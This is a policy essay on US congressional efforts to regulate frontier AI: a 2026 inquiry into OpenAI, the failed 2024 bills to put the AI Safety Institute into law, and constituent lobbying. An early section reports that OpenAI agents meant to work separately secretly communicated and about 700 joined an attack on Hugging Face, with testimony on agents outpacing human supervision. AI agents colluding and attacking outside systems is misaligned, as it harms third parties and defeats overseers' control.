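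The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chairs, and had taken no further action on it by June 2026. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included a similar evaluation programme and the chatbot bill in a much larger draft posted on her Senate website, so at least one other Republican supports the idea.

### The inquiry into OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave Congress a real case to investigate. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that more than 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack. The figures come from an assessment by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one was from Redwood Research.

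House members were the first to ask OpenAI for more information. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, requested the company's internal incident logs by 24 August, and OpenAI provided some of them a week late, Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reported. On 9 September, Hawley sent Altman a six-page letter with 16 questions and a deadline of 1 October. He wrote as chair of a Homeland Security subcommittee responsible for disaster management, rather than through the Judiciary subcommittee. On 10 September, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to judge its models.

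Hawley's main accusation was that OpenAI recklessly let the tests continue when it knew its agents were misbehaving. This may be true, but MeriTalk points out that the assessment he cited did not determine when OpenAI found out. His request for the rest of the evidence was better supported, because the assessors had been unable to query the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

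At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation to testify, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). Altman had come to the Senate in May 2023 and asked for a licensing agency. Congress can compel a witness with a subpoena, but a company can decline an invitation or ignore a letter, and may do so when the questions become risky for it. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that agents now worked too fast for people to supervise in detail, and that companies were using AI systems to watch other AI systems.

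Hawley used the hearing to promote a new bill that would make companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and he rejected industry proposals for an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the rules. Liability fits the Hugging Face case better than it would fit an epidemic, because the case had an identifiable victim and a company that could pay.

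Krishnan reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, called the inquiry a mild concession to public anger. That may be too harsh, since Hawley had already sponsored two bills on the subject, though neither had received a markup.

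Hawley will not chair the subcommittee for much longer. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), and any of these bills not enacted by early January will lapse. *US senator readies AI safety hearings*, in Tom's Guide, reported that Maggie Hassan, who cosponsored the Romney bill, plans AI safety hearings in the new Congress. She wants them partly because government testers got four leading chatbots to help plan terrorist attacks.

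## The attempt to write the AI Safety Institute into law

By the time company insiders testified to senators in September 2024, a committee in each chamber had approved a bill to give the AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis. The bills required far less of companies than licences or compulsory audits would have, and they had much wider support. OpenAI, Meta and groups that feared such companies might cause a catastrophe all wanted Congress to act. Neither bill became law.

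### Why the institute needed a law

The institute grew out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and began work inside NIST in early 2024. It studied how to measure the safety of AI systems, tested models and wrote guidelines for reducing risks. No law required the institute to exist, and the Republican platform of July 2024 promised to cancel the order. MeriTalk pointed out that this left the institute's future in some doubt.

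Cancelling the order would not automatically have closed the institute, because Congress had already told NIST to work on AI in general. But a new administration could have renamed it, changed its work or sent its staff elsewhere without asking Congress. An authorizing law would have required NIST to keep an institute with a stated purpose until Congress changed the law. It would also have made the institute easier to defend before the appropriators, though they could still have given it very little money.

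Neither bill would have made a company submit a model for testing. If a company developed a model that could write working attacks on hospital computers, the Center for AI Policy's model legislation would have barred its release without a permit. With a voluntary institute, the company would decide whether and when to offer the model for testing, and how much access to give. If the testers discovered the danger, they could tell the company and suggest a remedy, but the company could still release the model.

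Voluntary testing therefore works best with developers who already want help and worst with reckless ones. It still has some value, because in 2024 nobody had settled how to test a frontier model, and government employees who had spent a few years testing models for willing companies would be much better prepared to run a compulsory system.

### What the two bills would have done

On 18 April, Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Todd Young introduced S. 4178, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024). On 9 September, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who led the House task force, introduced H.R. 9497, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024). The table compares the Senate bill as the committee approved it with the House bill as introduced.

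| Subject | S. 4178 | H.R. 9497 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Place | Inside NIST, within 90 days | Under the head of NIST, with no deadline and only if money is available |
| Leader | Not specified | The head of NIST or someone that person chooses |
| Purpose | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Improve the measurement of AI's reliability, security and safety, and support voluntary standards |
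| Testing | Assess systems using public or volunteered information; a separate voluntary programme for testing large general-purpose models | Evaluate what AI systems can and cannot do; research on testing methods |
| Money | No amount for the institute | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 |
| Limits | No new enforcement power | No new enforcement or regulatory power; no company has to share data |
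| Expiry | Testing programme ends after seven years | Everything ends after six years |

The House bill dealt almost entirely with the new centre. The Senate bill also covered testing facilities shared with the Energy Department, international coalitions on standards, a nonprofit foundation to support NIST, and prize competitions on subjects including new materials and finding fentanyl at the border. Because the Senate bill covered so much, more senators had a reason to support it, but opponents also had more to object to.

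Extreme risks appeared mainly in the Senate bill's testing programme. NIST and the Energy Department would have given priority to AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own, and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The list did not include attempts by a model to deceive its operators or resist shutdown, though officials could have added to it. Under the House bill, NIST would have assessed how AI could create national security risks and supported research on risks "across several timescales". Officials could have used that phrase to justify work on loss of control, but the phrase did not require them to do any.

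The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) compares the bills clause by clause. The Future of Life Institute preferred the House bill's broader mission but the Senate bill's name for the body, because other countries also had "AI safety institutes". It criticized both bills for relying on voluntary cooperation and for using indirect language about testing. For example, the Senate bill had the body "supporting" red-teaming, which the Future of Life Institute thought government experts should do themselves. It also considered $10 million too little for the work the House bill described.

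One of its criticisms is based on a misreading. The table treats the Senate bill as limiting the new body to 30 employees and the House bill as limiting it to 15. Those limits apply only to the technical experts NIST may hire outside the normal civil service process. The Senate bill would have doubled the limit to 30 and kept the special process until the end of 2035. The House bill would have kept the limit at 15 and extended the process from 2027 to 2029, according to the Congressional Budget Office's summary in LegiStorm's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024).

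The bills also protected companies that cooperated. Under S. 4178, only the company and the institute could see material the company called confidential. The Future of Life Institute wanted an exception so that the testers could warn the Defense and Homeland Security departments, which seems reasonable if the material describes a weapon. H.R. 9497 would have let other agencies see a company's information, but no federal, state, local or tribal agency could have used it to regulate that company. Companies would probably have shared more with NIST under such a rule, but regulators could not have acted on some of the best evidence the government had.

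### The Senate Commerce markup

The Commerce Committee planned to consider S. 4178 in May 2024 but pulled it from the agenda, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). More delays followed. By late July, Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments. One would have replaced the whole bill with a ten-year halt to the regulations in Biden's order and in the AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House had published in 2022. The amendment would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department (Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024)). It had no cosponsors, but Cruz could hold up the bill without winning votes, because debating dozens of amendments could take hours that other senators did not want to spend.

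The markup finally took place on 31 July, just before the August recess. Cruz said the bill would put into law a "radical AI Safety Institute" run by White House officials and people from large technology companies. He also argued that federal officials would use agreements with foreign governments to bring European regulation into the United States without telling Congress. Nextgov/FCW's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) reports that he wanted AI laws to be "incremental and targeted" so the country would not lose to China.

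By that standard S. 4178 was a fairly good bill, since it created no duties for developers. Cruz made a better argument about what might come later, objecting that Biden had told NIST to guide other agencies in developing standards for regulating AI. Voluntary standards do sometimes become rules once a regulator or a court adopts them, and many safety advocates hoped for that. Cantwell replied that the foreign agreements were not binding and that setting standards with industry was the main reason the United States led in innovation.

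Cruz lost the two votes that mattered most to the institute. The committee voted 14 to 12, along party lines, against his amendment to cancel Biden's order, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). It also rejected his proposal that both chambers approve any international agreement on AI policy. Young was the only Republican who voted against the proposal.

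Two other Cruz amendments passed. One required the President to issue a directive, within seven days of the bill becoming law, forbidding federal agencies to promote a list of ideas. Some were about race and sex in general, including the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist. The rest were about AI, and agencies could no longer have recommended that developers check whether a system harmed some groups more than others. Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances* noted that this would affect many existing provisions on AI ethics. Because it would have applied to every federal agency, its effects might have been wider than the institute's. Supporters of civil rights rules would have had to accept the directive to get the institute.

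The other successful amendment covered outside fellows, contractors and consultants who worked for agencies on AI. Each fellow would have had to certify that they would not perform work reserved for government officials, and inspectors general would have checked every year who was paying the fellows. Nextgov/FCW describes the amendment as a prohibition on people linked to large technology companies, which is stricter than the text.

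The committee also accepted a long substitute from Cantwell and Young, which narrowed the institute's work. Their April text had called for "safe development" of AI, regular tests of what models could do, and guidelines for tracking incidents in which AI caused harm. The substitute's list of functions replaced "safe" with "reliable and secure", gave the institute only a supporting role in red-teaming, and dropped the work on incidents. Another provision barred China from the international coalitions until it met its trade commitments. The Future of Life Institute thought this went too far, because it could prevent technical talks on safety with a country that was building advanced AI.

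S. 4178 passed by voice vote, so there is no record of how each senator voted. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) shows that the CREATE AI Act, on computing resources for researchers, needed a recorded vote and passed 19 to 7. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) lists ten AI bills advanced that day, including measures on outside evaluation of AI, training for small businesses and a public awareness campaign. Cruz's Take It Down Act was among them, so he did not oppose all AI legislation.

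After a committee approves a bill, the chair has to report it formally before it can reach the floor, usually once staff have prepared a written explanation and cost estimate. Cantwell reported S. 4178 on 18 December, 140 days after the markup and 16 days before the Congress ended. The delay may not have mattered much, because Mintz thought Schumer was planning to attach AI provisions to a bill that had to pass at the end of the year.

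By then S. 4178 had nine sponsors: four Democrats, four Republicans and the independent Kyrsten Sinema. Few other AI bills had sponsors as influential as Schumer, the majority leader, and Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on Armed Services.

### The House Science markup

The House Science Committee moved faster, approving H.R. 9497 with amendments by voice vote on 11 September, two days after Obernolte and Lieu introduced it, according to The Lobby's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*. Its chair, Frank Lucas, and ranking member, Zoe Lofgren, were both original sponsors. This was the main difference from the Senate, where the committee chair had written that chamber's bill but the ranking member was trying to stop it.

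The bill eventually had three Republican and eight Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists endorsements from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Policy, among others. The House never voted on the bill.

Each chamber now had a bill, but the two differed on the body's name, its funding and how long it would last. Lawmakers had to write a common text and find a way to pass it in the few weeks left after the election.

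### The letter from 66 organizations

On 21 October 2024, 66 companies, trade associations, universities and advocacy groups wrote to Speaker Johnson, Schumer, Hakeem Jeffries and Mitch McConnell, the leaders of both parties in both chambers. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for technology companies, organized the letter with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson. The Software & Information Industry Association, which also signed, has made a copy available (SIIA, 2024).

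The signatories asked Congress to authorize the institute before the end of the year and to provide the "necessary resources", without naming a sum. They mentioned both bills but did not choose between them. They wanted the institute to do research and to test AI systems before companies deployed them, which was a little more specific than the House bill. They did not ask Congress to make the tests mandatory.

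The letter was mostly about American leadership. The only danger it named was that other countries would write the rules for AI if the United States did not. It did not mention catastrophe, biological weapons or loss of control. The omission was probably deliberate, since many of the signatories would not have signed a warning about extinction.

About 45 of the signatories were companies, investors or business associations, including the leading AI developers as well as Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Intel and the National Retail Federation. Perhaps eight worked mainly on the risks of AI, among them Encode Justice, a youth group, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group that published the 2023 statement on extinction. Nvidia, Apple, xAI and Andreessen Horowitz did not sign. Neither did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or the Future of Life Institute.

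The companies had good reasons to support the institute. It could give them a single federal body to talk to and technical standards that customers trusted. It could also represent American industry abroad, where the European Union was already writing binding rules. Its experts might know things about weapons that no company could find out for itself. Supporting it carried little risk because it could not compel companies to do anything. IBM, which had publicly opposed licences for frontier models, could sign without changing its position. Supporting the institute also gave companies an answer when a senator asked which AI legislation they would accept.

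The safety groups' most urgent reason was to keep the institute running if Trump won. They also expected that the government would need its own testers before it could enforce any serious rule. The Center for AI Policy signed even though it wanted licences, and it had already welcomed the Senate committee's vote in *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (Center for AI Policy, 2024). When staffers asked who else supported the institute, a small group could now name Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

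Companies and advocates could both support a voluntary institute because they did not have to agree on what came next. A company could see voluntary testing as a substitute for regulation, while an advocate could see it as preparation for regulation. Because the letter left that question open, it showed only that the coalition accepted a voluntary institute, not whether OpenAI or Meta would accept a compulsory one. The letter did not persuade OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to support S. 4178, which they had already endorsed in the week of the July markup.

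### The November letter

A month later, on 21 November, the Center for AI Policy organized a blunter letter to the same four leaders. SIIA (2024) published a copy with 11 signatories, who warned of an increasingly severe threat from fraud, hacking, terrorism, bioweapons and "misaligned autonomous AI agents". They asked Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, the two bills on the institute, and two more bills on how federal agencies buy and use AI.

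Only the Center for AI Policy, Encode Justice, ARI and SIIA signed both letters. None of the AI developers that had signed in October signed again. The new signatories included the Future of Life Institute, a Catholic social justice lobby and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. The companies may have stayed away because the second letter mentioned terrorism and misaligned agents, but that letter also covered more bills and came from a less well-connected organizer, and the Center may not have asked them at all.

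The signatories sent copies to four committees, including Senate Commerce. That was sensible, because the senior Republican on that committee was the main obstacle and neither letter was addressed to him.

### How the bill failed in December

The usual way to pass such a measure was to attach it to the defence bill. In September, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee had filed a package of 93 amendments to negotiate with the House after the election. According to Akin's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024), these amendments had support from both parties, the party leaders and the relevant committees. A measure unrelated to defence generally needs that kind of support to get in, so a senior committee member from either party can do a lot to keep it out.

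For a few weeks, the sponsors were hopeful. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported that members of both parties expected a law on the institute, and that Republicans were more confident than Democrats. Obernolte said he was "very optimistic". Johnson and Schumer were also discussing a wider package of AI measures that they could attach to a must-pass bill.

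The armed services committees released the final text of the defence bill on 7 December. Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported that it did not include the package Johnson and Schumer had discussed. *Tech Weekly, December 9, 2024* (2024), a newsletter from the lobbying firm Franklin Square Group, noted that the bill also left out the legislation on the AI Safety Institute. K&L Gates' *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025) reported that the CREATE AI Act was missing too, though many had expected the defence bill to be the last chance for AI measures in that Congress.

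The AI provisions that survived were about the government's own work, including an AI Security Center at the National Security Agency and pilot programmes for the military. Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2024) point out in *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* that none of these provisions substantially regulated the use of AI. Congress passed the bill on 18 December. On the same day, Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 and the Congressional Budget Office sent the House its cost estimate for H.R. 9497.

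Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) gives the best explanation for the failure. A few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, objected to several AI measures that other members had hoped to attach. Cruz regarded the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. The sponsors had accepted his amendments in July, but he still did not support the bills.

After the election, Cruz had even less reason to compromise because he was about to become chair of the committee and Trump had promised to cancel Biden's order. Supporters said Congress had to act in December because Trump might abolish the institute in January, but that possibility gave a senator who disliked the institute a good reason to wait.

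Schumer did not have the days needed to bring S. 4178 to the floor by itself over an objection. The sponsors might have done better with the House bill, which had a less provocative name, an expiry date and a ban on using companies' information to regulate them. But that bill might not have satisfied Cruz, who objected to the whole approach. The support of 66 organizations and the majority leader was not enough to overcome the objections of a few senators. The signatories had asked for very little, which may be why few of them had much to lose if they did not get it.

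### The institute's new name and its place in law

Trump cancelled Biden's order on his first day in office, but the institute survived. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a move away from regulation. The center would be industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and focus on national security dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that burdened American companies.

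The institute did not disappear as the advocates had feared, but they were right that a new administration could change it without a vote in Congress. A law might not have prevented much of this. H.R. 9497 would have replaced the word "safety" in the name, and both bills described the work broadly enough for Lutnick to choose his own priorities. But S. 4178 would have made him ask Congress before dropping the old name, and both bills would have required regular reports to Congress on some of the work.

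Members tried again in April 2026, when Lieu released the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a large collection of earlier proposals whose first substantive section would write CAISI into law. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the center would get $10 million, the same amount as in the 2024 House bill. Since that bill, frontier AI had become far more capable and the companies building it much richer.

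Obernolte introduced a separate bill on 18 June, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9363, which descends quite directly from his 2024 bill. The main section of the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* still has the heading "Artificial Intelligence Advancement and Reliability". But the bill's official description no longer mentions robustness, resilience or safety, and covers only leadership in the "research, development, and evaluation" of AI systems.

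At the House Science Committee's markup that month, Obernolte proposed amendments to raise CAISI's authorized budget to $100 million and to let it hire as many technical experts as it needed, then withdrew both. Members often offer and withdraw amendments when they want colleagues to discuss an idea that does not yet have the votes. The committee accepted an amendment from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, directing the center to study trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves, and another adding research on how to explain what AI systems do. These subjects are closer to loss of control than anything in the 2024 list of functions.

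No bill establishing the center in law appears to have passed by late September 2026, so the center still depended on executive action, as the institute had in 2024. The annual defence bill remained the most likely way to change this. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that most federal AI legislation enacted since the release of ChatGPT had been part of the annual defence bill.

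By then the institute had become part of a harder argument about preemption. Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft Great American AI Act, which relied on CAISI to help check developers, would also have overridden some state AI laws for three years. The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI, including Lieu, declined to support it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Obernolte and Lieu, who had written the 2024 bill together, could agree on a voluntary testing centre but not on what the states should give up in exchange for a stronger federal law. Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption when they introduced the Frontier Act in July, but the bill would still stop states from setting their own rules for developers on reporting catastrophic risks and on outside audits.

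Preemption also divided the signers of the October letter. ARI supported the proposals in the American Leadership in AI Act, but Carson accused the White House and the technology industry of "furiously lobbying" to replace state laws with voluntary commitments. He said that if Congress wanted a national framework, "Act I needs to be mandatory testing and evaluation, not preemption." This went further than ARI's request in 2024, which was for an institute without the power to require testing.

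In September 2026, ARI announced a programme to help legislators in all 50 states write AI laws. Carson said advocates could no longer treat the states as "a secondary front", because companies were already investing heavily there, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort*.

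## Letters, calls and visits from constituents

The companies and advocacy groups that campaigned for the AI Safety Institute in 2024 could offer members of Congress expertise and some political cover, but not many votes. Constituents, the people who live in a member's district or state, can vote for or against that member, and congressional offices handle contact from them through a separate system. Some advocates therefore tried to get ordinary people to write, call and visit. Anyone can do this, and it costs very little, but it is less clear whether it changes policy.

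### How an office handles a message

*How congressional offices process constituent communication*, a guide for people who want to influence policy by contacting Congress, describes the usual routine. Interns and junior staff check that the sender is a constituent and separate opinions about policy from requests such as help with veterans' benefits. They log each opinion by subject and pass it to someone who can answer. If the office already has an approved reply on that subject, a legislative correspondent normally uses it. If not, someone writes a new one, which the legislative director and chief of staff nearly always have to approve. In one survey the guide cites, the member also approved new replies in 42% of offices.

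A letter on an unusual subject can reach more senior people in a congressional office than another letter on a familiar one. In 2023, some offices may have had to decide their position on human extinction because a constituent wrote to them about it. The result could easily have been a polite standard reply that staff then sent to everyone else who raised the subject.

Much of what constituents write never reaches the people who work on legislation. In *Managing constituent correspondence*, Abernathy reports on a survey of staff in 107 House offices in 2013 and 2014. Nearly all the offices recorded every letter and email, and 79% recorded phone calls, but only 65% noted which side the constituent took. Most offices circulated a regular mail report to other staff. About a third of offices listed every issue in the report, 49% listed only the most common ones, and 17% listed none. Only nine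 offices said their report gave the numbers for and against.

Suppose an office receives 1,500 messages in a week, and 20 of them ask for AI safety rules. If the mail report lists only the top five issues, AI will probably not be among them, and the legislative assistant who covers technology may never hear about the 20 messages. Even if AI appears, the assistant may learn only that 20 people mentioned it, not what they wanted.

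Congressional offices check where a writer lives and usually set aside messages from non-constituents, but an outside group can ask a legislative assistant for a meeting, as Akash Wasil and the Center for AI Policy did. The assistant then wants to know what the group can explain and whom it represents. Offices also contact groups, especially when few constituents have written about a bill. Few people were probably writing about frontier AI in 2024, which would have given organized groups more influence over what staffers heard.

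In a mass email campaign, a group writes the text and its supporters add their names. Staffers estimate that these form emails make up at least two-thirds of what they receive, and many distrust them. In the Congressional Management Foundation's *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011), 53% of staff agreed that most such campaigns send messages without the constituent's knowledge or approval.

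### Which kinds of contact staff take seriously

The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that helps congressional offices with management, surveyed 260 staffers in late 2010. It asked 194 of them, all senior managers or people who handled mail, how much various kinds of contact would influence a member who had not reached a firm decision.

| Contact with the Washington office | "A lot" of influence | "Some" influence |
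|---|---|---|
| Visit from a constituent | 46% | 51% |
| Contact from a constituent who represents others | 36% | 60% |
| Personal letter | 20% | 70% |
| Personal email | 19% | 69% |
| Phone call | 14% | 72% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 8% | 74% |
| Form letter | 1% | 53% |
| Form email | 1% | 50% |

Visits have remained the most influential form of contact in surveys of congressional staff. Partnership for the Public Good's *Congressional Management Foundation Releases Report* says that 99% of staff in 2004 and 94% in 2015 expected visits to have at least some influence. The share who expected personal letters to have a lot of influence fell from 44% in 2004 to less than half that in 2010, according to the Congressional Management Foundation's *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*.

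The effort a message shows also affects how many an office needs to receive. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Congressional Management Foundation Resources* cites a finding that 70% of staff thought fewer than 50 personal emails would get their office's attention. Only 16% thought fewer than 50 form emails would make the office consider doing what the senders asked.

These survey answers probably overstate constituents' influence, since a congressional staffer is unlikely to say that lobbyists matter more than voters. *Writing Your Representatives*, an online review of the evidence, reports that lobbyists said policymakers pay more attention to them than to constituents. LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*, which draws on a survey of staff in 26 offices, is much more discouraging than these answers. It concludes that calls, emails, letters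 and social media messages rarely influence policy. Offices keep a rough count of the opinions expressed and send replies. Junior staff thought most of the messages were misinformed, badly timed or unrelated to anything the member was working on.

The two surveys are compatible. The Congressional Management Foundation asked what might sway an undecided member, while LegBranch asked what offices did with their mail. Most of that mail came from mass campaigns or concerned issues on which the member had already decided. Many members were still undecided about extreme risks from AI in 2024, so a well-timed personal letter on the subject had a better chance of influencing them than most mail did.

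### Experiments with state legislators

Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University ran an experiment in New Hampshire in which some state legislators received emails from constituents supporting smoke-free workplace bills (MSUToday, 2023). According to *Writing Your Representatives*, support on the critical votes rose by 20 percentage points after an average of three emails per legislator.

Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, describes a second experiment, which he ran with Rick Cole in Michigan in 2011. A coalition wanted a law requiring schools to adopt policies against bullying. The researchers randomly assigned some legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 calls, and others to receive none. A consulting firm phoned voters, read them a short description of the bill and, if they agreed to help, connected them directly to their legislator's office.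 Legislators in the groups that received calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Assigning legislators 65 calls rather than 22 made no detectable difference.

Bergan and Cole's *Call Your Legislator* (2015) notes that at least one conservative Christian group and some Republican legislators opposed the bill. But the press had given the subject little coverage, and Bergan expects contact to have less effect on more prominent and partisan issues.

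Outside advocates did worse in a different set of experiments. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four trials in two state legislatures, in which three lobbyists gave legislators information about pending bills. There was no significant effect in any of the trials. In the first, a disabled veteran lobbied for bills to help veterans, while an employee of the legislature's veterans' caucus gave the same information to other legislators. The employee raised support by an estimated four points, and the veteran did not raise it.

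That result fits the idea that legislators care who is speaking as well as what they say. The other three trials are weaker evidence, because they measured whether legislators tweeted their support, and hardly any in either group did. Most of the lobbying in those trials was also by email, which is a poor substitute for the repeated meetings lobbyists rely on.

### How far the evidence applies to AI in Congress

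None of these experiments took place in Congress, where members represent far more people. A New Hampshire legislator represents about 3,000 people, so three emails amount to one for every thousand. Matching that rate in a congressional district of 650,000 people, the average in 2008, would take 650 emails. Those emails would also compete for attention with more mail, since House offices received an estimated 65,000 emails each in 2020, or about 1,250 a week.

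*Writing Your Representatives* gives a median estimate of 2.2 million messages to change the outcome of one vote in Congress, with a 90% range from 810,000 to 17 million. A normal campaign would therefore have a small chance of changing an outcome. The estimate scales up state results by population, then doubles the answer because Congress gets more attention and more mail. Most of the calculation is based on two bills in two states, and the author holds the conclusion only weakly to moderately.

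A more basic difficulty is that both experiments measured votes on bills that were certain to reach the floor, and the main frontier AI bills of 2024 never did. Constituents who wanted the AI Safety Institute established in law had to persuade committee leaders to act, or persuade Ted Cruz to stop objecting. A few hundred personal letters from Texas might have had more influence than many thousands from the rest of the country, although the survey of staff was about members without a firm opinion, and Cruz had one.

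The subject also made good letters hard to write. The Congressional Management Foundation asked 87 staffers who handled mail what they wanted in a message, and 77% said it was helpful to explain a bill's effect on the district or state. A farmer can easily do this for a farm bill, but someone worried about losing control of AI can say only that the district would be affected like everywhere else. There was also no large group of victims in 2024, because the catastrophe these constituents feared had not happened. By contrast, the parents who attended the Senate's markup of the chatbot bill in 2026 could describe what had happened to their own children.

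In one respect, 2024 was a good time for constituents to contact Congress about frontier AI. As with the Michigan bullying bill, few voters had written about it and the parties had not yet taken fixed positions. By late 2026 the subject was much more prominent, and Bergan's caution suggests that each letter probably had less influence.

### PauseAI US and other local campaigns

PauseAI US, a volunteer movement that wants a global, indefinite pause on the development of superhuman AI, tells supporters that even a handful of letters to a congressional office can have an impact. A handful can sway a New Hampshire legislator, but the effect on Congress is much less certain. A few thoughtful letters might at least lead an office to write a reply on the subject.

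By May 2026, PauseAI US had counted 194 meetings with lawmakers, over 5,000 calls and emails, and more than 50 local groups in 25 states, up from nine groups when it advertised an earlier workshop. The meetings are more impressive than the calls and emails because personal visits rank first in the staff surveys, though some of the meetings were probably with staff. Under the model in *Writing Your Representatives*, 5,000 messages would have about a 0.25% chance of changing one vote in Congress, even if they were all about the same bill.

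PauseAI US trained volunteers at online events such as its *Nationwide Action Workshop*. PauseAI's *US Lobbying Guide* explains how someone with no background in politics can ask for a meeting. Some of the local advice was worse. PauseAI Phoenix told volunteers at its *Action workshop*, held in a public library, that lobbying was "a numbers game" and that the number of messages mattered much more than their content. Sending more messages does help an issue get into a mail report. But the Congressional Management Foundation's *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* reports that identical emails are becoming less effective, and a volunteer would probably do better to write one good letter than to send ten copies of somebody else's.

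Several online tools made form letters easy to send. *Writing Your Representatives* lists letters from ControlAI and from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, neither of which asked for a vote on a particular bill. Offices often log messages as for or against a numbered bill, so a general warning about extinction is hard to record. PauseAI US did ask its newsletter readers to write about a specific proposal, the ten-year moratorium on AI regulation that Congress considered in 2025. Even after that fight, *Writing Your Representatives* found no newsletter or mailing list devoted to letter-writing on AI safety, though animal welfare groups had several for their cause.

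A constituent who speaks for other constituents ranks second in the table, and a small coalition in Pittsburgh tried to use that advantage. *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives* recommends recruiting a few local organizations, listing them on a simple website, and asking the member's district office for an in-person meeting. The organizer began lobbying while the coalition was still small and thought this was the right decision. National groups found it harder to claim a local following. The youth group Encode Justice signed both autumn 2024 letters on the AI Safety Institute, but representatives could not tell from its signature how many young people in their districts agreed.

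PauseAI organized *PauseCon US*, a four-day conference in Washington in April 2026, where volunteers from across the country would train and then visit the offices of their own members of Congress. It also planned a demonstration outside the Capitol on 13 April. The combination was sensible because each office would hear from a constituent and reporters could photograph the demonstration.

### The university teams on Capitol Hill

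On 24 February 2025, the Center for AI Policy brought teams from 14 universities to the Rayburn House Office Building to show staffers the dangers of AI through demonstrations, according to its *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025). Visitors could try tools that designed new viruses, imitated voices and misrepresented where drones were deployed. Fonseca writes in *U.S. Capitol — AI Congressional Demo Speaker* that he and a colleague presented work on AI safety and on explaining how AI systems reach their answers.

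Many staffers came, along with Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, who spent half an hour at the exhibits. In a later summary, the Center for AI Policy described the demonstrations in stronger terms, saying they showed how AI could design bioweapons and seize control of armed drones. A tool that can design a virus is not itself a bioweapon, because someone still has to make the virus and spread it. Inviting staffers made sense because those who saw the exhibits could judge this for themselves.

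Green-Lowe thought a single university student group could seem idealistic or naive, while 20 groups together could claim to represent "America's future". The students were also constituents, so the Center could introduce them to their own members of Congress. After the event, the Center expanded the network to 25 colleges and began recruiting through national associations of teachers, social workers, psychologists and firefighters. Those recruits could have made the issue much less abstract, since a firefighter, for example, can explain what a cyberattack on the emergency call system would do to one town.

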